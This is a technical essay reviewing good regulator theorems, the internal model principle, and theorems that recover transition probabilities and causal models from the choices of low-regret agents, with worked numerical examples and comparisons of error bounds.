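The usual objection is that this notion of a model is very weak. The proof assumes that the regulator observes S directly, so the conclusion only rules out unnecessary randomness. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth points out that a regulator that just copies S would count as a model of it, however complicated the system. Alfred Harwood notes in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) that a regulator that ignores S can count too. For example, in a deep cellar where the weather has no effect,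 a thermostat that is always off is optimal, and its setting is a constant function of the weather.

Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. Harwood repeats an example from a primer by Daniel Scholten, in which a thermostat reliably holds a room at 350°F. The outcome entropy is close to zero, even though the room is too hot to live in.

### Two repairs

In the first of Wentworth's repairs, the regulator sees only some evidence X about the state S, such as instrument readings, and tries to maximize expected utility. The best action depends on a reading x only through the posterior P(S | X = x). Two readings with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and the simplest optimal regulator treats them alike. It behaves like a regulator that computes the posterior, discards the reading and then decides, though it may work differently inside.

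Wentworth wasn't sure whether the same result holds for entropy. Expected utility can be maximized separately for each reading, but entropy can't be minimized that way. For example, a thermostat that makes the room comfortable on every cold day and freezing on every hot day leaves no uncertainty on either kind of day, but if the two are equally common, the overall outcome entropy is 1 bit.

Harwood proved the entropy version in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), allowing for randomness in the outcome as well. If a regulator chooses at random between two actions at reading x, and its behaviour at every other reading is held fixed, its distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the two distributions it would produce by always taking one action or the other at x. Entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts, and strictly more if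 the parts differ. So one of the two fixed choices gives lower entropy than the mixture, unless both give the same distribution of outcomes. The same argument applies to two readings with the same posterior. Harwood stresses that the result constrains only the regulator's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure.

Wentworth's stronger repair does constrain the regulator's internal structure. For example, a night clerk reads the instruments and leaves a note for a day clerk, who finds out only in the morning which decision is needed. Suppose one set of readings implies a 60% chance of rain and another implies 70%. If some possible decision depends on whether the chance is above 65%, the clerks can act optimally only if the two sets of readings lead to different notes. If the note must also carry as little information as possible, then two sets of readings that imply the same chance of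 rain must lead to the same note. The note therefore records only the posterior chance of rain, though it can use any encoding.

In the theorem, the note is a regulator's memory. The main premise is that for any two different posteriors, at least one possible task calls for different behaviour. This is related to the phrase "every decision problem" in Blackwell's theorem. The conclusion is about an internal part only because the theorem assumes that the part exists and that there is a penalty for storing information in it.

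However, the theorem requires the agent to be exactly optimal and to use exactly the minimum memory. Suppose the 65% decision comes up on one day in a hundred and a wrong choice reduces utility by 0.05 units. A clerk who writes the same note for 60% and 70% loses at most 0.0005 units a day on average. Nayebi's theorems address how much a nearly optimal agent must remember in cases like this.

### An approximate version

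Concavity also gives an approximate good regulator theorem. The derivation is elementary, and none of the works above contains it.

Call a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state a plan. In the weather example there are 3³ = 27 plans. A random regulator behaves as if it drew a plan h with some probability w(h) on each occasion and then followed it. Its distribution of outcomes is the corresponding mixture of the plans' distributions, so by concavity

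H(Z) ≥ Σ w(h) · H(h),

where H(h) is the outcome entropy of plan h. A random regulator therefore does no better than the weighted average of its plans, and the best possible entropy H* belongs to some plan.

Now suppose that every non-optimal plan has an entropy of at least H* + g. If the regulator puts total weight W on non-optimal plans, the right side is at least H* + gW. So a regulator within ε of the optimum satisfies

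W ≤ ε/g.

If ε is 0.01 bits and g is 0.1 bits, the regulator follows a non-optimal plan at most 10% of the time. This is a stability theorem with a linear rate. It also covers Harwood's set-up if plans assign actions to readings instead of states.

As with Mantel's theorem, we can keep what the inequality discards and get an equation:

H(Z) − H* = Σ w(h) · (H(h) − H*) + Σ w(h) · D(p_h‖p).

Here p_h is the distribution of outcomes under plan h, p is the regulator's overall distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in bits. The last sum is the penalty for inconsistency, and it is zero only if all the plans the regulator uses have the same distribution of outcomes.

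This term matters when several plans are optimal. Suppose a thermostat could keep the room either always comfortable or always freezing. Both plans have zero entropy, so W is zero for any mixture of them, and the simple bound allows the thermostat to choose between them by tossing a coin every day, even though that would give an outcome entropy of 1 bit. By the full equation, a thermostat that uses only these two plans and is within 0.01 bits of the optimum has to follow one of them more than 99.9% of the time, but the equation doesn't determine which one. If two optimal plans have the same distribution of outcomes, the regulator can mix them in any proportion without increasing the outcome entropy.

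In the original weather example, the best plan has zero entropy and the next best has 0.918 bits. The simple bound therefore implies that a thermostat with an entropy of 0.01 bits follows a wrong plan at most 1.1% of the time. If its only fault is that it sometimes fails to heat on cold days, the true figure is 0.26%.

The bound gets much weaker in larger problems because g can be tiny, as with the near-ties discussed earlier. Suppose a regulator faces 1,000 equally likely situations and could produce the same outcome in all of them. A plan that mishandles just one situation has an entropy of about 0.0114 bits, so g can't be larger than that. If ε is 0.01 bits, the bound on W is at least 88%. Yet a regulator could follow such a plan every day and still get 99.9% of situations right. The bound makes the regulator look worse than it is because W gives a plan with one mistake the same weight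 as a plan with a thousand.

More seriously, the approximate theorem's conclusion is as weak as the exact one's, because tracking the slack in a proof can make a conclusion robust but not more interesting. The approximate theorem shows that a nearly optimal regulator mostly follows optimal plans, but an optimal plan may be to do nothing. The switched-off thermostat in the cellar has ε = 0 and W = 0, and it has no model of anything.

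### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance directly. They considered it inferior to correct an error after it occurs. A cow's muscles and liver, for example, start to produce more heat when its blood cools, but by then the temperature has already fallen, so some variation is unavoidable. Engineers rely on error correction anyway, and in the 1970s Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham worked out what it takes for the error to vanish in the long run. Wonham (2018) summarizes their result, the *internal model principle*, in two assertions meant for a very general class of systems. If a controller works from error feedback and regulates perfectly, it contains an internal model. If perfect regulation also survives small changes in the system's parameters, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model.

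A car's cruise control shows why. Let e be the difference between the car's speed and the target speed, and suppose e changes at the rate d + u, where d is the effect of the hill and u is the controller's correction. The hill's slope is constant, but the controller isn't given its value.

The simplest controller sets u = −ke for some gain k. The error then settles at a nonzero value, e = d/k, where the correction cancels the effect of the hill. For the error to settle at zero, the controller has to keep producing u = −d while its input is zero. A controller without memory always produces the same output when its input is zero, so it can hold the error at zero on only one slope.

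The standard solution is to add a stored number m that grows at a rate proportional to the error, and to set u = −ke − m. The system can settle only when m stops changing, which requires e = 0, and then m = d, so the controller contains a copy of the disturbance. It also copies how the disturbance behaves, because m stays constant when the error is zero, just as the slope stays constant. If the disturbance were a wave of known frequency, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same frequency.

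This is a much better notion of a model than a function from states to actions. But the principle requires the error to be exactly zero, and the obvious approximate version fails in the same example. If d = 1, a controller with no memory has a settled error of 0.01 with a gain of 100, and 0.0001 with a gain of 10,000. The deficit goes to zero as the gain grows, but the controller never stores a number that tracks the hill. *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems* (2021) says that simple high-gain feedback can also make the settled error as small as one likes in a class of nonlinear systems. When the disturbance repeats with a known period, the designer can instead add internal oscillators and leave the gain alone, so a small error doesn't show which method the designer used.

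A limit on the gain would exclude the method without a model. Suppose that d can be anything from −1 to 1, and that a memoryless controller's output changes by at most k for each unit of error. Its output must settle at −1 on one extreme hill and 1 on the other, so the two settled errors differ by at least 2/k, and one of them is at least 1/k in size. If k is at most 100, any controller that keeps the settled error below 0.01 on all these hills must therefore use something besides the current error, which could be a memory or a sensor that measures the slope. Real motors and sensors limit the gain, so the premise is realistic. The limit plays the same role as Altair's cap on the length of a program.

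Control theorists have studied approximate regulation. *"Class-Type" Identification-Based Internal Models in Multivariable Nonlinear Output Regulation* (2018) presents a controller that adapts its internal model as it runs, and the remaining regulation error is directly related to the error in identifying the model. Performance therefore depends on the model's accuracy when a controller is designed to use a model, but the result doesn't show that another controller with the same performance would need one.

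The principle also has an abstract form, which drops the linear equations and keeps only states and rules for updating them. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) list its assumptions, including one that they find hard to motivate. The whole system has to end up in a set of target states and stay there. After that, the controller's next state has to depend only on its current state, since there is no error left to respond to. Under these and some further assumptions, the controller's states form a simplified copy of the environment's, and the two change in step.

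The requirement that the controller runs by itself is the hardest part to make approximate. Harwood explains in *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025) that in real control systems the error becomes small but never reaches zero, so the controller keeps responding to it. Harwood doubts that rounding small errors to zero would solve this for every system, because in a chaotic one the rounding errors may compound. A rounding error of one millionth that doubles at every step reaches about 1 after 20 steps.

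Harwood also objects that the exact principle covers cases where nothing is controlling anything. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, satisfy its conditions, so each counts as a model of the other. An agent's world model should change when the world does, but moving the hands of the Brighton clock does not change the one in Aberystwyth.

### Models that an observer supplies

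Baltieri and colleagues connect the principle to Bayesian reasoning by showing that a controller with an internal model in this abstract sense can be interpreted as tracking which states the environment might be in, without assigning probabilities to them. This reasoning is degenerate, though, because the controller's conclusions never depend on what it observes.

The same four authors later proved a more general theorem in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). They call a deterministic agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its deterministic environment stay in a given set of good states forever. The proof uses a set of joint states, all of them good, that the system never leaves once it has entered. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in this set and treat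 the list as the agent's belief. They prove that these beliefs always update consistently, meaning that after each action and observation, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief and the observation leave possible. The agent also always "believes" that its goal is currently met.

A thermostat should keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. It switches the heater on below 20°C and off above 24°C. At each step, the temperature rises by at most one degree if the heater is on and falls by at most one degree if it is off. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19°C and 24°C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20°C and 25°C. If the thermostat's belief is true at the start, its belief at every later step is also true.

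The theorem needs very few assumptions, and its conclusion is correspondingly weak. Virgo and colleagues apply it to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one unchanging belief. They accept this result and call the model trivial. They regard a model as partly the observer's choice, so different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same system. This view resolves apparent counterexamples to the good regulator theorem, but it doesn't help determine whether a system physically contains a planner or a world model.

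This theorem, too, does not cover near-perfect regulation. If a thermostat lets the room slip out of range for one minute a year, whatever the starting point, there is no set of good states that the system never leaves, so the theorem gives the observer no beliefs to attribute. An approximate version would have to allow a small probability of leaving the set, and Virgo and colleagues say that the extension to random systems is not obvious.

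### The information in an optimal policy

Harwood and colleagues' n log m result is about how much a policy reveals about the environment, not whether the agent has a model. The agent observes the state, has no memory and never randomizes, so its policy assigns one of m actions to each of n states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies. If every environment is equally likely at first, an optimal policy carries 10 log₂ 4 = 20 bits of information about the environment.

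The proof uses a symmetry between actions. For any two policies A and B, we can swap the effects of their chosen actions in every state where those actions differ. Policy B then moves through the new environment exactly as A moved through the old one, and every other policy likewise has a counterpart. So if A was optimal before the swap, B is optimal after it. Swapping entries in a list of probabilities doesn't change volumes, so the set of environments where A is optimal is as large as the set where B is optimal. Ties between policies occur only in a set of environments with zero volume, so the policies divide the space of environments into 1,048,576 parts of equal volume. Learning which policy is optimal tells the observer which part the environment is in, which is log₂ 1,048,576 = 20 bits of information.

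The number doesn't depend on the reward function, as long as the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. It is also the same whether the agent maximizes its discounted reward, its average reward or its total over a fixed number of steps (with a minor condition if there is only one step). Writing down one of 4 actions for each of 10 states takes 20 bits whatever the agent's goal, and the theorem shows that all 20 are information about the environment. But the environment has 360 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides only about one eighteenth of a bit per probability.

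The result also depends on the observer's initial beliefs. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any initial beliefs that treat the actions symmetrically, and show that no initial beliefs can make the figure larger. Asymmetric beliefs can make it smaller. If the observer already knows that one particular action is best everywhere, the observer learns nothing from seeing the optimal policy, as with the thermostat in the cellar.

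Harwood and colleagues prove nothing about suboptimal policies. They list as an open question whether one can bound the information in terms of δ when a policy performs within δ of the optimum.

The minimum information an agent's choice must carry about its environment is easy to calculate for a single choice between two actions. Suppose each action's probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. The optimal choice then carries exactly 1 bit. If the agent may lose up to 0.1 in success probability, it must still take the better action in the 81% of environments where the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1. In the other 19% it can toss a coin. Its choice then carries 0.81 bits, the minimum for any rule within this tolerance. With a tolerance of δ the minimum is (1 − δ)² bits, so for small δ the loss of information is about 2δ bits.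 This calculation doesn't apply to tasks with many steps, because the choices affect one another.

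## Recovering transition probabilities from low regret on many goals

A policy that is optimal for a single reward function contains too little information to determine all the transition probabilities of its environment. Richens and colleagues therefore consider an agent that accepts many different goals. An observer who knows what the agent would choose for each goal can work out every transition probability to within a stated error.

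### The agent and its goals

The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state, can use the whole history, and never randomizes.

The simplest kind of goal is to reach one of a set of target states, or to take a particular action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these simple goals, and its *goal depth* is the length of the list. A composite goal is a set of alternative sequential goals, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has two alternatives and a depth of 3.

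A *bounded* agent with parameters δ and n has regret at most δ on every composite goal of depth at most n, meaning that its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

### A bet on a count

Suppose an observer wants to know P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer gives the agent a composite goal that amounts to a choice between two bets on N attempts, where each attempt consists of going to s, taking action a and seeing where it leads. The agent chooses a bet by its first action: if it takes a, it succeeds if at most k of the N attempts that follow lead to s′, and if it takes some other action b, it succeeds if more than k do.

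The agent's first action commits it to one of the bets. Either bet then requires it to keep returning to s and taking action a. It can always get back to s eventually, and the goal has no time limit, so the number of attempts that lead to s′ has a binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the probability that this number is at most k. The agent's probability of winning is at most F(k) for the low bet and at most 1 − F(k) for the high bet.

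As the observer raises k from 0 to N, an optimal agent takes the high bet while F(k) is below ½ and then switches to the low bet. It switches when k reaches the median of the binomial distribution, which lies within 1 of the mean, NP. So at the switch, k/N differs from P by less than 1/N.

For example, let P be 0.3 and N be 50. Then F(14) = 0.447 and F(15) = 0.569, so an optimal agent switches at k = 15 and the observer's estimate is 15/50 = 0.3. The observer can find the switch with a binary search, which takes about six questions.

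An agent with regret of at most δ can take the low bet only if F(k) is at least (1 − δ)(1 − F(k)), and the high bet only if 1 − F(k) is at least (1 − δ)F(k). For δ = 0.1, it can take either bet only where F(k) lies between 0.474 and 0.526. No k in the example falls in that range, so the agent still has to switch at 15. With δ = 0.5 it can switch at 14, 15 or 16. Even with δ = 0.9, when the agent may lose up to 90% of its best chance of success on every bet, it has to switch somewhere from 11 to 19. This puts the estimate between 0.22 and 0.38, which is within 0.08 of P.

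To get a bound for every P, N and δ, Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It states that a random quantity exceeds its average by t or more standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + t²). The agent's choices guarantee that the distribution has a share of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) on each side of the switch, so the switch is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)). The goal has a depth of n = 2N + 1, because it has one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt. Putting these together gives their Theorem 1:

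error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the bound is 0.068, and for δ = 0 it is still 0.065. Most of the bound's size comes from the Chebyshev inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that if an agent with δ = 0.1 switches at 15 out of 50, P must be between about 0.287 and 0.316, so the estimate of 0.3 is off by at most 0.016. Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper bound for small δ and large n, with an error of order δ/√n + 1/n.

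The bound limits the absolute error, so it allows large relative errors for rare events. If P is 0.001, fewer than 693 attempts will more likely than not produce no successes. On bets with that few attempts, an agent that thinks the transition is impossible does as well as one that knows the true probability. The two agents' performance starts to differ only at a depth of 1,387.

### Goals for the next step only

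Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that no other method could do better for agents that only pursue goals for the next step. To be optimal, such an agent only has to know, for each state and each set of targets, which action is most likely to lead to a target. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

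A short-sighted agent's choices still contain some information. If the agent prefers a to b, then a is at least as likely as b to lead to the target. An observer who starts with a uniform prior on each of these two probabilities would raise the expected value for a from 1/2 to 2/3. But the choice compares two unknown probabilities, so it can't bound either one, whereas a bet on a count compares an unknown probability with k/N, a number the observer has picked.

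### Recovery in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices.

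For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and 0.155 with goals of depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, and stayed at 0.031 up to depth 600.

The errors that remain at great depth probably come from the agents' own inaccurate beliefs about the environment. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent sees each combination about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average. With deeper goals, the observer therefore seems to have recovered the agents' slightly wrong beliefs more and more precisely. Richens and colleagues note that Theorem 1 still holds if we measure an agent's regret by its own world model instead of the true environment,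 but the observer then recovers the agent's model.

None of the agents met the premise of Theorem 1, because at every depth each had a regret of 100% on some goals. Recovery still worked as long as the average regret was low. When Richens and colleagues compared agents by the greatest depth n at which their average regret stayed within 4%, the recovery error fell roughly as 1/√n. A guarantee for such agents needs a theorem whose premise is about average regret, as in Nayebi's theorems.

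The bets in this experiment were simpler than those in the proof of Theorem 1. They offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, which easily produces near-total failures by the agent. Suppose P is 0.3, but an agent believes it is 0.31 and must choose between 155 successes in a row and 500 failures in a row. It chooses the successes, which are actually about 4,000 times less likely, so its regret is 99.97%. But both probabilities are below 10⁻⁷⁷, so the mistake reduces its chance of winning the bet by less than 10⁻⁷⁷.

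All these agents had world models by design. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test agents built without one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 excludes agents that randomize, and these can do fairly well on the bets without knowing anything about P. If an agent tosses a coin to choose its bet, it wins with probability ½F(k) + ½(1 − F(k)) = ½, whatever P is. The best possible chance of winning is at most 1, so the agent's regret never exceeds 50%.

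An agent that randomizes still has to know P if δ is below ½. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an observer can then recover P with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. To do this, the observer has to know the agent's choice probabilities and find the k at which the low bet becomes the more likely choice. With δ = 0.1, an agent that randomizes has to favour the low bet once F(k) exceeds 0.556, whereas one that never randomizes has to take it once F(k) exceeds 0.526. Randomizing therefore gives an agent a little more freedom, which raises the error bound for P = 0.3 at depth 101 from 0.068 to 0.113.

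Cifuentes extends the result to agents that can't see the state, only an observation that depends on it. Surprisingly, the same bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that moves at random will reach s and take action a repeatedly, and each time it has the same chance P of arriving at s′. Since the test goals have no time limit, moving at random after the first action is as good as any other policy. The only decision that matters is the choice of bet, which can be calculated from P.

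The agent's first action on each test goal is therefore its answer to a question about P. Richens and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that nobody can train an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks unless it learns a world model. That follows if the tasks include these bets. But an agent could be very good at navigating its environment and very bad at judging whether more than 15 of 50 attempts will succeed, and Theorem 1 wouldn't apply to it. An agent can also do well on the bets without any skill at navigation.

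Cifuentes suggests that the result may fail if the goals also require the agent to be quick, because then moving at random is no longer optimal. The result does fail in some environments if the goals refer to observations instead of states. If all states look the same, the optimal policies for such goals don't depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent's choices need not contain any information about them. Nobody has yet worked out which transitions an observer can recover from goals stated in observations. This matters because few real agents see the full state of the world.

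### Goals with two alternatives

The bets in Theorem 1 are easy to describe in words but enormous when written as composite goals. For a goal with 50 attempts, each possible sequence of successes and failures is a separate alternative, so there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, alternatives.

Cifuentes shows that two are enough. The agent chooses between r successes in a row, with probability Pʳ, and s failures in a row, with probability (1 − P)ˢ. These are essentially the bets from the experiment by Richens and colleagues. If the agent is optimal, its choice shows whether log(1 − P)/log P is above or below r/s. By varying r, the observer can estimate this ratio, and therefore P, with an error of order log n/n. For 50 attempts the error bound is about 0.16, which is worse than Theorem 1's. For 5,000 attempts it is about 0.0034, which is better than Theorem 1's 0.0065.

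The rate stays the same for any δ below ½, because a small regret hardly affects these bets. Each additional success in the run multiplies the run's probability by P. If P is 0.3, a tolerance of 10% is equivalent to less than a tenth of one success, so it shifts the point where the agent switches by at most one step.

The theorem's weakness is that it requires the agent to choose well between two very unlikely events. With P = 0.3, the chance of 50 failures in a row is about one in 55 million. A wrong choice still counts as a large regret, because δ is a fraction of the best possible chance. But an agent trained by trial and error would almost never experience the difference. The bets in Theorem 1 don't have this problem, because the better one always wins at least half the time.

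### Certifying single transitions

An agent may know some parts of its environment well and others badly. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes low regret only on goals about one particular transition, and recovers that transition's probability.

Their bets are also slightly different. The agent chooses between exactly k successes in N attempts and exactly k + 1. The second result is more likely when P is above (k + 1)/(N + 1), so an optimal agent's switch places P between two neighbouring multiples of 1/(N + 1). For δ below ½ and P strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that

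error ≤ 1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.3 and 50 attempts (a depth of 101), this gives 0.039 when δ is 0.1 and 0.010 when δ is 0. The theorem's statement describes N as the goal depth, which would give 0.032 and 0.005, but in the proof N is the number of attempts. The table compares the bounds for P = 0.3 at two depths.

| Bound | Depth 101, δ = 0 | Depth 101, δ = 0.1 | Depth 10,001, δ = 0 | Depth 10,001, δ = 0.1 |
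|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.0065 | 0.0068 |
| Cifuentes, random policies | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.0079 | 0.0086 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.0001 | 0.0264 |

At δ = 0.1, the bound from Lu and colleagues is the best of the three at depth 101 and the worst at depth 10,001. Theorem 1 overtakes it at a depth of about 580. The bound from Lu and colleagues falls behind at greater depths because, with 5,000 attempts, exactly 1,450 successes and exactly 1,451 are almost equally likely, so an agent with a regret of 10% can choose either. It can switch anywhere from about 1,392 to 1,613 successes, and this range grows in proportion to the number of attempts. On the bets in Theorem 1, the same agent has to switch within about 3 successes of the correct value, 1,500.

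Lu and colleagues use their theorem to certify transitions. Their algorithm uses the agent's choices to calculate an interval that must contain P if the agent's regret is at most δ. It certifies the transition if the true P lies in this interval, so it needs the true probability, or a good approximation, as an input. An auditor who knows P can check whether the agent acts accordingly, but nobody can use the full procedure to discover an unknown P. The errors they report for certified transitions are low partly because a transition is certified only if the true value lies in the same interval as the estimate.

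Certification can still be useful in an audit. In a 625-state maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. Few transitions pass a strict test, though. In a 20-state environment, 7.3% of the transitions they tested passed at δ = 0.01 with their n set to 100, and 40.2% passed at δ = 0.15.

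Lu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for agents that fail the tests. Suppose an agent has regret above γ on some goals, and someone constructs a model of the environment in which the same behaviour has regret of at most δ, where δ is less than γ. The model must then be wrong about some transition by an amount of order (γ − δ)/n. They conclude that the 1/n term in their upper bound is the best possible, but the upper bound is about agents that pass the tests, and the lower bound doesn't apply to those agents.

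An agent that passes can reveal much more if the observer uses other composite goals. The following elementary construction isn't in any of these papers. Suppose P is neither 0 nor 1, and take 21 attempts. Treat the last 20 as ten pairs, and require each pair to contain exactly one success. Success followed by failure is exactly as likely as failure followed by success, so the pairs act as ten fair coin tosses and encode a random number from 0 to 1,023. Let the agent choose between betting that the first attempt succeeds and betting that the random number is below c. The chances of winning are in the ratio of P to c/1,024, so an optimal agent's choices for different values of c determine P to within 1/1,024, using goals of depth only 43.

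With m pairs and a regret of at most δ, the same argument gives

error ≤ δP/(1 − δ) + 2⁻ᵐ.

For an optimal agent, the error can therefore shrink exponentially with depth, but success is unlikely, as with the long runs. For P = 0.3 and ten pairs, the better bet wins about once in 20,000 tries when c/1,024 is close to P.

### Regret and depth

In all these results about choices, the distance is the error in P. If we take δ alone as the deficit, none of them is a stability theorem at a fixed depth, because their bounds stay above zero when δ is 0. Part of the remaining error in Theorem 1 comes from the Chebyshev inequality, but some is unavoidable. The agent's choices on a finite set of goals can only show how P compares with finitely many thresholds, so small enough changes in P usually leave all those choices the same.

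The corresponding exact theorem is that an agent optimal at every depth determines every transition probability. An actual agent can fall short of this by having some regret δ and by being competent only up to some depth n, so the deficit has two parts, δ and 1/n. The bound from Lu and colleagues goes to zero only if both parts do, whereas the bound in Theorem 1 goes to zero as 1/n does, for any fixed δ below 1.

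Depth can make up for regret because the same δ is a stricter requirement at greater depth. Suppose P is 0.3, and an agent believes it is 0.29 but otherwise plans perfectly. With 50 attempts, this error leads the agent to bet wrongly that at most 14 will succeed, which gives it a regret of 19%. With 5,000 attempts, the same error leads it to bet that at most 1,450 will succeed, and its regret is 93%.

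Another reason regret often grows with depth is that shortfalls compound when a task is repeated. An agent with 90% of the best possible chance of completing a task once has only about 10% of the best possible chance of completing it 22 times in a row. Lu and colleagues use this argument to show that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal must be optimal if its regret stays below a fixed δ < 1 at every depth.

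The impossibility holds only for policies without memory, whereas Theorem 1 allows agents to use the whole history. A policy without memory always does the same thing in a given state, so it fails completely on the depth-2 goal of taking action a in state s and later taking action b in the same state. An agent with memory could be optimal on every goal except one, where it has a regret of 10%, and it would then satisfy δ = 0.1 at every depth. That case is contrived, however, since the agents in the experiments failed completely on some goals, and a tester who measures a regret of 10% at depth 101 has no reason to expect the same at depth 10,001.

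### Reading value estimates

An observer who can look inside the agent may not need deep goals. Many reinforcement-learning agents store estimates of how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring, for each goal. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover transition probabilities from these estimates.

The value of an action is the reward in the next state plus the discounted value of continuing from there, averaged over the states the action can lead to. If the observer knows all the values and rewards, only the transition probabilities in this average are unknown, and each goal provides one linear equation for them. One goal is often not enough. In a maze, two cells at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the value of an action doesn't show which of them it leads to. A second goal elsewhere in the maze can separate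 them. In a finite environment with random transitions, having as many goals as states is enough, provided their equations are independent. If the transitions are deterministic, a single goal is typically enough.

This result fits the form of a stability theorem better than Theorem 1 because the number of goals is fixed and the error in the recovered probabilities goes to zero with the error in the value estimates. Letcher and colleagues prove tight error bounds for finite environments, with a constant that depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability P and otherwise to another. If the two states are worth 1 and 0, the action is worth P, and an error of 0.001 in its estimated value shifts the recovered P by 0.001. If they are worth 0.51 and 0.50, the same error shifts P by 0.1.

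However, the deficit here is the error in the value estimates, and low regret doesn't guarantee that this error is small. Adding 10 to all of an agent's estimates makes them badly wrong without changing any of its choices. In the experiments by Letcher and colleagues, performance and model accuracy were still closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They trained one agent to move a simulated robot arm to target positions, using only four goals, and recovered a model of the arm's motion from the agent's value estimates. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching target speeds, a kind of goal the original agent had never been given. These results don't show whether the original agent used such a model when choosing its actions.

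## Recovering causal models from robustness to change

An observer can also learn about an environment from an agent with only one goal, if the agent keeps doing well when the environment changes. The observer then recovers a causal model, which describes how the parts of the environment affect one another.

### A hose and a wet lawn

Suppose it rains on 30% of nights. The next morning, a lawn is dry with probability 0.1 if it rained and 0.7 if it didn't, since dew sometimes wets the lawn even without rain. These facts make up a small *causal Bayesian network*. Such a network has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, and it gives the probability of each of the variable's values for every combination of its causes' values. Here the only arrow runs from rain to wetness.

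An *intervention* changes a variable from outside. Someone who sees that the lawn is wet should raise the probability of rain from 30% to 56%, but someone who hosed the lawn should leave it at 30%. We can't predict the effect of hosing the lawn from a table of how often rain and wetness occur together, because the table is equally consistent with rain causing wetness and wetness causing rain.

A *distribution shift* is a change in these probabilities between the setting where an agent learned and the setting where it acts. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats shifts as interventions. The simplest interventions replace a variable's value using a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as "always wet" or "swap wet and dry". A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another otherwise.

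### The theorem and its assumptions

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret under all these shifts and mixtures, an observer can compute an approximate causal model from its policies. Regret δ is the loss in expected utility, with utility scaled from 0 to 1. The agent receives a description of each shift and must choose a policy without further training. They compare the agent's situation to that of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment.

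The observer has to know the agent's utility function and the list of variables in the environment, which must include all common causes. The agent's decision may affect its utility directly, but not by changing the environment. No single policy can be best under every shift, because an agent with such a policy would be robust without knowing anything. The agent also has to cope with interventions on every variable, including those it can't observe, and with losing some of its usual observations.

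The theorem recovers only variables that affect the utility, directly or through other variables, and there are exceptions even among these. If a variable changes how widely some quantity varies but not its average, the best decision may never depend on that variable, and then the agent's policies contain no information about it. Richens and Everitt show that such cases have zero volume in the space of possible environments, so the theorem holds for "almost all" environments.

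If δ is 0, the observer recovers all the arrows and probabilities exactly. If δ is positive, the error in each probability is at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

### Mixing two interventions

Suppose an agent guesses each morning whether the lawn is dry or wet, without seeing it. A correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The observer wants to know p, the probability that the lawn is dry after a night without rain.

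The first intervention keeps all rain off the lawn. The lawn is then dry with probability 0.7, so an optimal agent guesses "dry". The second intervention hoses the lawn, and the agent guesses "wet". Now mix them, keeping the rain off with probability q and hosing the lawn otherwise. The lawn is dry with probability pq, so "dry" is the better guess when pq is above ½. As the observer raises q from 0 to 1, the agent switches from "wet" to "dry" at

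q* = 1/(2p).

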